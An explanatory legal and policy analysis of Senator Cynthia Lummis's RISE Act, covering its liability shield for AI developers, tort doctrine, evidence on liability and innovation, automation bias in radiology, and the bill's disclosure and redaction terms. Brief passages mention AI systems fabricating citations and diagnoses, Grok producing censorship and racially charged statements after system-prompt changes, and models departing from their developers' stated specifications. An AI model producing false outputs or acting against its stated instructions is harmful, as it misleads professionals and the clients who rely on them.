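# Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act and its liability shield for AI developers

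## Who Cynthia Lummis is and why she proposed the bill

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, S. 2081, on June 12, 2025. The bill would make an AI developer immune from civil suits over errors its product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it for a client. In exchange, the developer would have to publish both a technical description of the product and the instructions that shape its behavior, and tell professionals about its known failures.

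Lummis, born in Cheyenne in 1954, is a rancher with a law degree from the University of Wyoming. She first won a seat in the state legislature in 1978 and served there for most of the time until 1995. She was state treasurer from 1999 to 2007 and represented Wyoming in the US House from 2009 to 2017. In January 2021 she entered the Senate, where she has become a leading author of bills on digital assets such as cryptocurrency. She also sits on the Commerce Committee, which received the RISE Act.

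### The law on who pays for an AI error

Civil liability is a legal responsibility to compensate someone for harm. Most of the suits at issue fall under tort law. Brookings's *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes tort law as the law of civil wrongs that cause injury and for which the victim can sue.

If a radiologist relies on an AI tool that misses a tumor, the patient could sue the radiologist for malpractice, which is a professional's failure to meet the standard of care owed to a client. Courts often take that standard from the profession, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *Built to Blame*. The patient could also sue the developer for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The patient wouldn't need a contract with the developer, because a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put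 at risk, according to the legal-affairs publication Lawfare. The bill would leave developers open to suits for recklessness, a more serious fault in which the defendant knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway.

Under strict product liability, a patient suing a developer has to show that the product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings and that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer then pays even if it was careful, as the Congressional Research Service explained to members of Congress in *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026).

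State judges developed most of these rules case by case, and RAND, in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, describes the variation between jurisdictions as considerable. For AI, the main open question is whether software counts as a product. The Congressional Research Service notes that many courts have confined strict liability to tangible goods such as cars and drugs, but some have recently extended it to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with a minor, a federal district court let product claims proceed over design features such as missing age verification, but dismissed the parts of the claim based on what the chatbot had said. It also let the plaintiff sue Google as the maker of a component. A wrong diagnosis or an invented court citation looks more like the chatbot's speech than like a missing age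 check, so even a court that follows *Garcia* might not apply strict liability to it.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. He adds that no state court has clearly settled whether AI is a product. Importantly for this bill, he also notes that negligence law allows recovery for purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. The radiologist's patient has a physical injury, but a lawyer's or financial adviser's client usually loses money, so developers' present exposure to those clients may be small.

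### Lummis's reasons

In the press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis's office argued that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that a patchwork of state standards creates uncertainty that discourages investment in AI for professional use. Her office regarded the risk as unlimited, according to NBC News' *New GOP bill would protect AI companies from lawsuits*. That is at least arguable for medicine but seems overstated for law and finance, given the limit on economic loss.

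The rest of Lummis's case is that doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers should check an AI system's output and answer for the advice they give. They can only do that if they know what the system can and cannot do, so the bill makes disclosure a condition of immunity. Lummis denied that she was proposing "blanket immunity" and pointed to the duty to publish. On X she presented the bill as a bargain. CryptoRank's *Lummis says the RISE Act protects AI developers from liability* (2025) summarizes her posts as saying that developers must be transparent, professionals must use sound judgment, and if both do so, the law should not punish innovation when mistakes happen. Another post, quoted by VentureBeat (2025), was aimed at the AI companies: "we can't let labs write the rules in the shadows." That line would suit a mandate better than this bill, which makes publication voluntary and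 rewards it with immunity.

The press release also describes the Act as clarifying that professionals keep their duty to verify what an AI system tells them, but the bill's text contains no such clarification. Its only operative rules would change the position of developers, and no provision places a duty on a doctor or a lawyer. Professionals already have that duty. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper on fabricated material in legal filings, restates the rule that attorneys who sign and submit a filing are responsible for its content, whichever tool drafted it.

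A bill's findings state why Congress is acting and create no rights or duties of their own. Five of the seven in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* follow the press release fairly closely:

- AI is spreading through health care, law and finance (finding 1).
- Unclear liability impedes its use there (finding 3).
- Many systems reveal little about their limits and default instructions, which makes it hard for professionals to judge them and for courts to divide responsibility fairly (finding 4).
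- Professionals have an obligation to understand their tools (finding 5).
- Clear transparency standards, together with liability rules, would promote responsible innovation (finding 6).

None of them mentions the patchwork of state law, although the bill would override part of it.

Findings 2 and 7 concern AI's effects on society as a whole. Finding 2 notes that industry leaders have discussed artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that would match or far exceed human abilities, and that these could "fundamentally reshape the society of the United States". Finding 7 concerns AI that may affect "the future of human civilization" and calls for an approach that balances innovation, transparency and responsibility. The bill's rules address false or incomplete outputs that harm a professional's client. They set no capability threshold and have no provision on catastrophic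 risk.

The public record only partly explains this mismatch. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of the coming years of AI, disclosed on X that the nonprofit behind it, the AI Futures Project, had advised Lummis's office during drafting. The project is a plausible source of findings 2 and 7, but Kokotajlo did not say who wrote them in the remarks that VentureBeat reported, and Lummis's press release does not mention superintelligence.

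Someone worried mainly about superintelligence could also want the bill for the transparency its disclosure terms require, even if they cared little about malpractice. One general-purpose model may serve a lawyer and millions of other people, so a developer that published the model's instructions to gain immunity for professional use would be publishing them for everyone. This reason is an inference from the bill's text, and Lummis did not give it in her press release.

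### Whether liability deters innovation

The economic premise is much older than AI. In 1990, the management scholar Michael Porter argued that American product liability was so extreme and uncertain that it held innovation back. The strongest support comes from medical implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied a sudden rise in legal risk for companies that supplied raw materials to implant makers.

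In 1990 Vitek, the leading producer of jaw-joint implants, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with these implants. Many patients then sued DuPont, the wealthy company that had supplied the polymer for Vitek's implants. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Suppliers responded by pulling out of the implant market generally, including types of implants not involved in the lawsuits.

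In the working version of the article, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared US patenting in implants with patenting in other medical devices, using applications from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failures would not drive the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to suppliers abroad, and data on device approvals showed a decline too. DuPont's own innovation did not decline. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not subtract any gain from fewer injuries.

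Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo call that part of their analysis illustrative.

This is a strong precedent for Lummis. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because a large supplier of a general-purpose input may abandon customers who bring in little revenue and a lot of legal risk. A company that licenses its language model to thousands of businesses is in roughly the same position as DuPont, and a start-up that builds a diagnostic tool on the model is in the position of the implant makers. But the 1998 law protected only the supplier, and a patient with a faulty heart valve could still sue the firm that made the valve. The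 RISE Act defines a developer as anyone who creates or modifies an AI product, controls its design or sells it under their own name, which includes the start-up. The implant study therefore supports a shield for the model company but not its extension to the start-up.

It also shows that damage from liability would show up as model companies refusing to serve hospitals or law firms, or pricing them out. Lummis's press release cites no such case. Liability could still be deterring AI companies even though, as Ramakrishnan notes, they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new systems, since DuPont kept innovating as well.

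Lawsuits seem to do more limited damage when they target the firm that made the product. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) examines suits of this kind. The working version (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During active litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants became about 40 percent less likely to seek federal approval for a new product in the category under dispute. The drop did not spread to neighboring categories and ended soon after the litigation, and the firms' patenting did not slow. Devices that came out during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones.

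The safety result is central to the argument against Lummis's premise. A firm that has to pay for the injuries its product causes saves money by making the product safer, and immunity removes that saving. Two earlier studies that Galasso and Luo review are also hard to reconcile with the premise. In 1993 Viscusi and Moore found that large US firms with higher liability insurance costs tended to invest more in research. In 2017 Galasso and Luo found that states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits later had less medical device patenting. Their explanation is that doctors who fear being sued want safer equipment.

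That last study slightly supports Lummis's case. Her bill would leave doctors liable, so developers would still face some pressure despite their immunity, at least where doctors can tell a safer tool from a riskier one.

Recent relevant writing on AI liability contains more argument than measurement. In *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, a paper for a 2024 workshop, Amir, Chriki and Omer argue that tort liability makes firms too cautious when a technology is new. They also argue that it fails the people it should compensate, because many legal-AI providers are young companies without the assets to pay, and their users cannot afford to prove what went wrong. They propose insurance as a remedy. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study with mock jurors, acknowledges that wider liability could slow small developers but still recommends it, in a form that would let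 a victim collect the full loss from any one of the negligent parties who deployed or used the system.

*Operational Agency* (2026) comes closer to Lummis's third finding. It says the main chilling effect comes from legal uncertainty and the loss of public trust after well-known failures, but it proposes clearer standards for judging fault. This exposes a weakness in her argument, because uncertainty is a reason to have a clear rule, and a rule holding developers liable would be just as clear as one shielding them.

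Immunity is easier to defend if developers disclose risks in exchange for it. Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same problem in cyber insurance, where parties bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Data on medical devices partly support this. Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration kept some injury reports, covering 100 product categories, in an undisclosed database. Galasso and Luo used those reports to show that public information about injuries significantly affects the likelihood of litigation. A developer that publishes its product's failures may well be helping people sue it, so it is reasonable for it to want something in return.

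It is hard to say how much immunity a developer should get in return for disclosure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification, which it considers a crude substitute for liability insurance. An insurer can charge more for an unsafe design or refuse to cover it. Under the RISE Act, a developer that published the required documents, kept them current and avoided recklessness would have the same immunity however often its product erred.

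## Which errors the immunity covers and who would bear the loss

Return to the radiologist whose AI tool misses a tumor. Suppose the radiologist misses it too, and the patient sues both the radiologist and the company that sells the tool. Under the RISE Act, the company would escape the suit if the answer to each of these questions were yes:

1. Is the company a developer?
2. Did its product make an "error"?
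3. Was the user a learned professional serving a client?
4. Had the company published the required documents and kept them current?
5. Did the company avoid recklessness and willful misconduct?

The text of the RISE Act does not assign the burden of proof. Defendants normally have to prove an immunity they rely on, so the developer would probably have to prove most of the conditions for immunity.

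### Developers and resellers

The bill counts anyone who modifies an AI product as a developer, so a hospital that retrains a purchased tool on its own scans might claim the immunity for its part in an error.

A firm that builds on someone else's model will find it harder to qualify for the immunity. To be immune, a start-up that licenses a language model and sells it as a diagnostic assistant must itself release the model specification, which includes any constitution used in training and the guidance given to human raters. The start-up did not write these documents and may never have seen them. It can presumably republish them if the model's maker has made them public, but it seems to have no way to qualify if the maker has kept them secret. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) warned engineers that a gap in an upstream vendor's documents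 could leave the firm that deploys the system exposed.

The model's maker has the opposite problem, because the bill defines "artificial intelligence" but not "artificial intelligence product". If the product is the diagnostic assistant, its specification includes the start-up's system prompt, which the maker does not control. Congress could fix both problems by making each company responsible only for the documents it holds.

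### Errors

The bill's definition of "error" has two parts. The first covers any output, action, recommendation or material omission that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. The second covers any failure to do something that the product expressly or implicitly represents itself as able to do. If a tool sold for finding tumors misses one and reports a clean scan, the error meets both parts, because the result is false and foreseeably harmful and the tool has failed to do what it was sold to do.

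Foreseeability, which helps the plaintiff in an ordinary negligence suit, helps bring an error within the developer's immunity under the RISE Act. If a company never tested its tool on scans from older machines, although any reasonable company would have, it would be immune for the tumors the tool missed as a result of that ordinary negligence. The bill therefore covers careless mistakes as well as the honest ones VentureBeat described. The immunity also seems to cover strict product liability, because it applies to "civil liability" without naming a type of claim.

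Oddly, an error that no developer could have foreseen falls outside the first half of the definition. A careful company is unlikely to be found negligent for such an error, but it could face strict liability in a court that treats software as a product. For immunity, it would have to rely on the second half of the definition.

The second half also protects vendors from liability for some marketing claims. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* (Tordjman, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that vendors may bear some responsibility if they used specific performance claims to sell a tool. Under the bill, a tool that fell short of those claims would have made an error, and the vendor would be immune unless it had committed fraud or known that the claims were false.

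The immunity covers errors, so a privacy suit could probably go ahead if the tool leaked accurate patient records, because that output would not be false or incomplete. It is less clear whether the immunity would override a contract. A hospital might persuade the vendor to promise reimbursement for any malpractice payout the tool causes, but the immunity is not limited to tort claims, so the vendor could try to invoke it to avoid reimbursing the hospital.

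### Professionals and clients

A learned professional must have specialized training, hold a license or other official authorization, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise independent professional judgment when using tools such as AI. A client is someone who engages the professional, relies on their judgment, and has a relationship with them governed by professional rules. Patients seldom meet the radiologist who reads their scan, but a court would probably accept that the hospital or the referring doctor engaged the radiologist on their behalf.

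The bill's immunity does not cover consumer chatbots. If a patient uploaded a scan to a chatbot at home and the chatbot wrongly called it clear, the patient could sue the chatbot's developer just as before. The immunity also does not cover AI that acts without a professional. A resolution in the American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) notes that the company Doctronic obtained authority, under a Utah pilot project, for its AI to renew prescriptions independently. The RISE Act would give Doctronic no immunity for a harmful renewal that no physician had reviewed.

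The requirement of independent judgment is the closest the bill comes to the duty to verify outputs that Senator Lummis's office described, but it is only part of the definition of a learned professional. If a radiologist accepted the tool's clean result without looking at the scan, the developer might lose its immunity. A court could decide that radiologists as a profession exercise independent judgment and leave the immunity in place. It could also remove the immunity by deciding that this radiologist exercised no independent judgment on this scan and so was not a learned professional at the time.

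The wording "when using tools" favors the stricter reading, under which the company's protection would depend on conduct it can't observe. The patient would try to prove that the radiologist had accepted the result without checking it, because that would both establish malpractice and allow a suit against the company. The company and the radiologist would insist that the radiologist had looked carefully. If they succeeded, the patient might get nothing, since a radiologist who looks carefully and still misses a subtle tumor may not have been negligent.

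### Recklessness

Section 4(b) withholds the immunity for recklessness and willful misconduct but defines neither. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of state law, treats people as reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that make it obvious, and fail to take a precaution whose burden is so small relative to the danger that the failure shows indifference. The company that never tested its tool on older machines was probably just negligent. If it had run the test, found that the tool missed a third of the tumors, and kept selling it for those machines when a simple fix was available, it would be much closer to reckless.

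To qualify for immunity, the company has to tell radiologists about the failures it knows of, which proves that it knew. A plaintiff could then argue that it was reckless to sell the tool at all. The company would reply that its warning let radiologists work around the problem. That reply seems good only where a workaround exists, such as not using the tool on machines where it fails.

The bill's exceptions to immunity also omit gross negligence, which many courts place between ordinary carelessness and recklessness. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, which shields nonprofit volunteers, does not protect them from liability for gross negligence. The RISE Act might therefore give a grossly negligent AI developer more protection than a nonprofit volunteer has.

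### Who pays for the missed tumor

Suppose the patient's damages are $3 million, and a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer and 40 percent to the radiologist. Without the bill, the developer would normally end up paying $1.8 million and the radiologist $1.2 million, if both could pay. If the developer is immune, the outcome depends on state law.

Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, so the radiologist would owe $3 million. A defendant who pays more than their share can usually recover the excess from the others, but the developer's immunity would probably block that claim too. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only their share, so the radiologist would owe $1.2 million and the patient would lose the other $1.8 million.

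The bill contains no rule on whether a jury should count an immune developer's share of the fault. If the jury leaves the developer out, the radiologist is the only party assigned fault and owes all the damages, even under several-only liability.

| Situation | Radiologist owes | Developer owes | Patient loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No immunity | $1.2 million | $1.8 million | $0 |
| Immunity, joint and several liability | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
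| Immunity, several-only liability, developer's fault counted | $1.2 million | $0 | $1.8 million |
| Immunity, several-only liability, developer's fault not counted | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
| Immunity, developer alone at fault | $0 | $0 | $3 million |

States differ on these rules. Massachusetts keeps joint and several liability. Wyoming, Lummis's own state, has several-only liability, and its statute counts the fault of everyone who contributed to the harm, including those who are not parties to the suit. A Wyoming patient would therefore probably lose the $1.8 million. In Texas, a defendant owes the full amount only if they bear more than half of the responsibility. The Texas Supreme Court remarked in *Galbraith Engineering v. Pochucha* (2009) that a defendant may point to a responsible third party who has a defense to liability. A Texas radiologist found 40 percent responsible would probably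 owe $1.2 million.

California limits each defendant's liability for pain and suffering to their own share of the fault, but it does not limit liability for economic losses such as medical bills this way. In dividing fault, its supreme court has counted some immune parties and not others. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), it counted the fault of an employer whom workers' compensation law protected from suit. In *Richards v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), it refused to count the fault of tobacco companies because it understood their statutory immunity to mean they had committed no tort.

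The RISE Act's immunity looks more like the employer's. The text does not declare the developer blameless, and its definition of "error" includes harm that a reasonable developer could have foreseen. If courts agreed with this reading, patients would bear much of the loss in several-only states. Even where the radiologist owed the whole $3 million, the patient might struggle to collect it, because physicians' malpractice policies often cover only up to $1 million per claim.

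### The comparison with drug law

The closest established rule is the learned intermediary doctrine, which most states apply to prescription drugs. Manufacturers generally have to warn the people who use their products. But patients get prescription drugs through a physician, who knows their history and can weigh the risks, so the manufacturer meets its duty by giving the physician an adequate warning.

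This doctrine only determines who must receive the warning. A patient can still sue over a contaminated batch or a defective design, although design claims against drug makers are hard to win. The warning must also be adequate, which normally means covering risks the manufacturer should have known about. The RISE Act requires developers to tell professionals about "known" limitations, and in return protects them from more than failure-to-warn claims.

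In the radiology example, suppose the company warned radiologists that its tool performs poorly on scans from older machines. By analogy with drug law, that warning would defeat a claim that the company had failed to warn, but not a claim that it should have trained the tool on such scans. Under the RISE Act, the company would be immune from both claims.

The analogy is also weaker than it looks because a physician who knows a drug's side effects can decide whether it suits a particular patient, while a radiologist who knows that a tool misses 5 percent of tumors still has to work out which scans contain the missed tumors.

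### Whether professionals catch AI errors

Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, objected that the bill puts most of the risk on professionals and requires little of developers beyond publishing technical documents. He is right about the risk in states with joint and several liability, but elsewhere the patient may bear the loss. His objection matters most if professionals can't reliably catch the errors they would be liable for.

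The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI and once without. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23.3 percent of readings, compared with 63.3 percent when they read the same scans without AI. The figure fell from 60 to 46.7 percent for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings, and the results concern false alarms rather than missed lesions.

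An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience gives less protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and inexperienced readers' from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main set were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

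Other results are more encouraging. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 instances in which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76, including 52 in which the AI had missed a fracture, the same kind of error as in the tumor example. But the count excludes AI mistakes that most of the radiologists accepted. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if it came from AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8 percent, against 85.0 percent when a human did) because the AI raised more false alarms.

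Professionals catch many AI errors but miss many others, and inexperienced professionals seem to miss more. The bill does not distinguish between a first-year radiologist and a veteran.

Developers also influence how many errors professionals catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Developers usually design the screen on which a radiologist accepts or rejects a finding, so they partly determine how much effort a correction takes. This is a good reason to leave some liability with them.

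Juries may add to the pressure on doctors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) adds that physicians may face liability for ignoring AI tools as they become standard. Under the RISE Act, a radiologist who defers to such a tool would answer for its mistakes without the developer, though overruling it also carries legal risk.

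### Unlimited exposure and the value of human review

Felix Shipkevich, a lawyer, defended the immunity by arguing that developers would otherwise face limitless exposure for outputs they cannot practically control. His worry about strict liability is reasonable, but it is a poor argument for immunity from negligence claims, because a careful developer is not negligent. A bill that barred only strict liability would address most of his concern, and the company that skipped the tests on older machines would still have to pay.

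Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, raised a different problem. Human review can make results worse, because AI alone may outperform a doctor working with AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI from Population* describes some evidence for this from a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided physicians.

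That trial used GPT-4, which is several generations old. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI still did not clearly beat AI alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* discusses a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which covered tasks well beyond medicine. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, but they beat unaided people in 85 percent of the studies.

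Abbott's point therefore holds for some tasks, which is awkward for the bill. A company whose AI reads scans alone would be fully liable for its errors. If the company sold the same AI to radiologists, it could be immune, even if the radiologists made the results worse. The bill would give developers a financial reason to keep a professional involved whether or not the professional helps, partly because injured people could sue the professional instead.

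### What professional and industry bodies want

The American Medical Association, the American College of Radiology, the American Association for Justice (the main trial lawyers' group) and the US Chamber of Commerce do not appear to have published positions on the RISE Act, though some have taken positions on related questions.

The trial lawyers' group would presumably oppose the bill. Its chief executive described its campaigns against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and against immunity for trucking brokers in *The House version of the "big, beautiful bill" would block consumer protections* (Lipsen, 2025). A year later, *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity* (Lipsen, 2026) listed the group's current fights in Congress and left out the RISE Act, perhaps because the group did not consider the bill an immediate threat.

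The American College of Radiology has concentrated on who may use imaging AI. *Model Legislative Language* (2024), the College's working draft, defines the qualified user as a licensed physician and includes requirements for human oversight. This fits the bill's assumption that a professional stands between the tool and the patient, but it does not settle who should pay when the physician and the tool both miss something.

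The physicians' position conflicts most directly with the bill. In the *AMA Point of View Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published six weeks after Lummis introduced the RISE Act, the American Medical Association called for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. Its standing policy would place liability on whoever is best positioned to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm, which for a flaw in training data is normally the developer. Under the same policy, physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. If Congress gave physicians that protection and developers the RISE Act's immunity, a patient harmed by a hidden flaw could have nobody to sue.

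## What developers would have to publish and keep current

The immunity depends on three disclosures: a model card, a model specification, and documentation for the professionals who use the product.

### The model card

A model card is a technical document about an AI product. The RISE Act would require it to cover training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and the developer's safeguards against errors. A radiologist could learn from a good card what kinds of scans a tool was trained on and how many tumors it missed in testing, and a lawyer could look up how often a research tool invented citations.

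The bill requires the model card to be consistent with industry standards and at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", but it does not list the tests a developer must run or the figures it must report. A court would have to decide who the peers are. If it compared the tool with its best-documented rival, few companies would qualify for the shield, but if it chose a typical rival, the standard would change with common practice.

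AI developers' disclosure is generally poor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 major developers on disclosure. IBM got 95 points out of 100, xAI got 14, and the average was 40. Stanford University (2025) called this a significant decline from the year before, but the researchers had also changed the indicators, which may partly explain the drop. Companies were most secretive about computing power and training data, and the bill's model card must cover the sources of that data. According to the website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the category for basic model information.

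Even a model card that looks complete can lack information a professional needs. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten cards for openly available models. All ten explained the quality of the data, process or results, but descriptions of the factors that affect accuracy were scarce. In radiology, a warning about scans from older machines would be one such description. The sample was small, though, and included no products made for doctors or lawyers.

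Justin Bullock, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that model cards may give a false sense of security if nobody audits them. This seems right, because the company would design the tests, run them and choose which results to report. A radiologist who read that an AI tool finds 95 percent of tumors might check its clean results less carefully, even if the company had tested it mainly on easy scans. Patients could still sue over fraud or knowing misrepresentation, and a card based on sloppy tests might fail the comparison with peers, but both remedies come after someone has been hurt.

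### The model specification

The model specification consists of the instructions a developer uses to shape its product's behavior across users. The bill's definition includes:

- the system prompt, and any other text or images the product receives that the user can't see;
- any constitution, meaning a guiding document that the developer uses in training;
- the guidance for human raters whose feedback helps train the product.

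Small instructions in a system prompt can matter to a professional. Simon Willison, a software developer who compares the system prompts Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, found that Anthropic had told Claude Fable 5.1 to keep caveats brief and to explain things only at a high level unless the user asked for depth (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). A lawyer who knew this could ask for the exceptions to a rule.

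The radiologist would probably learn less, because a tool that only marks suspicious areas on scans may have no system prompt or constitution. Its specification might be only the company's instructions to the doctors who graded its training examples, if those doctors count as raters.

The clause on hidden inputs is too broad. Many products fetch documents in the background before they answer, such as a patient's earlier records or a law firm's confidential files. Read literally, the bill would make the developer publish those documents. A court would probably limit the clause to material that shapes the product's behavior across users, because the first half of the definition has that limit. Congress could easily make this explicit.

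The specification would also tell the public what goals a company tries to give its models. Its definition covers the product's intended "goals" and includes constitutions, even those used when one AI system trains another. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which advised Lummis's office on the bill, complained that the bill does not require companies to disclose these goals and values. He is right that disclosure is optional, because a company that doesn't want the immunity can keep the whole specification secret.

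A published specification shows what the company intended, which may differ from what the model learned. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow its specification, partly because training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with it. Publication is still useful because, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) argues, it lets outsiders check whether a model matches its maker's stated intentions.

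Publishing system prompts could also expose instructions that few people would approve of. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, describes two unauthorized changes in 2025 to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, one that caused political censorship and another that led Grok to make racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing its prompts.

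### Documentation for professionals

The documentation for professionals would probably be the most useful to the radiologist. It must clearly and conspicuously describe the tool's known limitations, the ways it fails and the work it is suited to. The bill does not require this documentation to be public, although the public model card must also cover limitations.

The duty covers only "known" problems, so a company that runs fewer tests has fewer failures to report. It also leaves less evidence that it knew of a danger, which could matter if a patient accused it of recklessness. The bill's main check on this is the comparison with peers' model cards, since the card of a company that tested much less than its rivals might not be rigorous enough.

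OpenAI cannot reliably tell which users of a general-purpose product like ChatGPT are lawyers, so it would probably have to show the documentation to everyone. A general warning that the model sometimes invents facts would be little help to a lawyer, who needs to know whether it does so more often with, say, state court decisions. The bill does not specify how closely the documentation must fit each profession.

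### Redactions

A developer may redact parts of the model specification, but not the model card or the documentation for professionals. It may redact only information that would reveal trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety, and it must provide a written justification with each redaction.

A legal research tool's system prompt might contain a secret method for ranking court decisions and an instruction not to mention that the tool's database is two years out of date. The company could probably redact the ranking method. The instruction looks harder to redact, because lawyers who don't know about it could give clients outdated advice. But the bill does not define "safety", and the company might argue that it covers only physical danger, which a legal tool seldom poses.

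The bill does not allow redactions for security reasons either. VentureBeat pointed out that publishing prompts and known failures gives attackers more information to use. If a system prompt includes instructions for resisting attacks, these presumably relate to safety, so the developer would have to publish them or give up the immunity.

No agency or auditor would review the redactions. The bill does not specify who must receive the written justifications, and it does not require the developer to keep an unredacted copy. In practice, a court would examine a redaction only after someone had been harmed and had sued.

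The AI Futures Project worried that companies would redact too much under the guise of protecting intellectual property. Kokotajlo suggested making them explain why each redaction serves the public interest. This would be stricter than the bill, which only requires a company to explain why the passage is a trade secret, but someone would still have to check the explanations.

The bill gives developers one strong reason to redact carefully. Immunity depends on publishing a specification without improper redactions, so a court that found an improper redaction could deny immunity even for errors unrelated to the hidden passage.

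### The duty to update

Under Section 4(c), a developer has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. If the company releases a new version of its tumor tool on March 1, it has until March 31 to update the documents.

- If the tool's error harms a patient on March 20, the company keeps its immunity under this section, because the deadline has not passed.
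- If the error harms a patient on April 10, the company loses its immunity only if the missing update proximately caused the harm.

Proximate cause means, roughly, that the harm was a sufficiently direct and foreseeable result of the failure. Suppose the new version is worse at finding tumors in dense breast tissue and updated documentation would have disclosed this. If the patient had dense tissue and the radiologist would have looked harder after a warning, the patient could probably prove proximate cause. If the patient did not have dense tissue, the warning would have made no difference and the company would stay immune. It might also stay immune if the radiologist never read the documentation.

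Under the bill, a developer that misses the deadline loses the shield only if the lapse causes harm, although VentureBeat reported that missing the deadline was enough. The bill is less clear about how much immunity the developer would lose if a missing update injured one patient. The text could mean the developer loses immunity for the whole product, though a court might limit the loss to that patient's claim.

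The AI Futures Project also objected that 30 days could be too long in a crisis. The delay is harder to defend for a newly discovered failure than for a routine release. If the company learned on March 1 that its tool was missing tumors in dense tissue, it could argue it had until March 31 to tell radiologists. A patient harmed in the meantime could reply that the company was reckless to stay silent, or that Section 4(a) separately requires documentation of "known" limitations, with no grace period.

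A company could make a temporary change without ever having to publish it. For example, it might alter its system prompt on March 1 and restore the old one on March 20, before any deadline arrived. The Grok incidents show that even a short-lived instruction can matter to the public.

The 30-day grace period also fits poorly with Section 4(a), which requires developers to publish the model card and specification before deployment and to maintain them continuously. If every new version counted as a new product, developers would have to publish its documents before releasing it, and the grace period would be pointless. Courts try to give each provision some effect, so they would probably require publication before the first release and allow 30 days for later versions.

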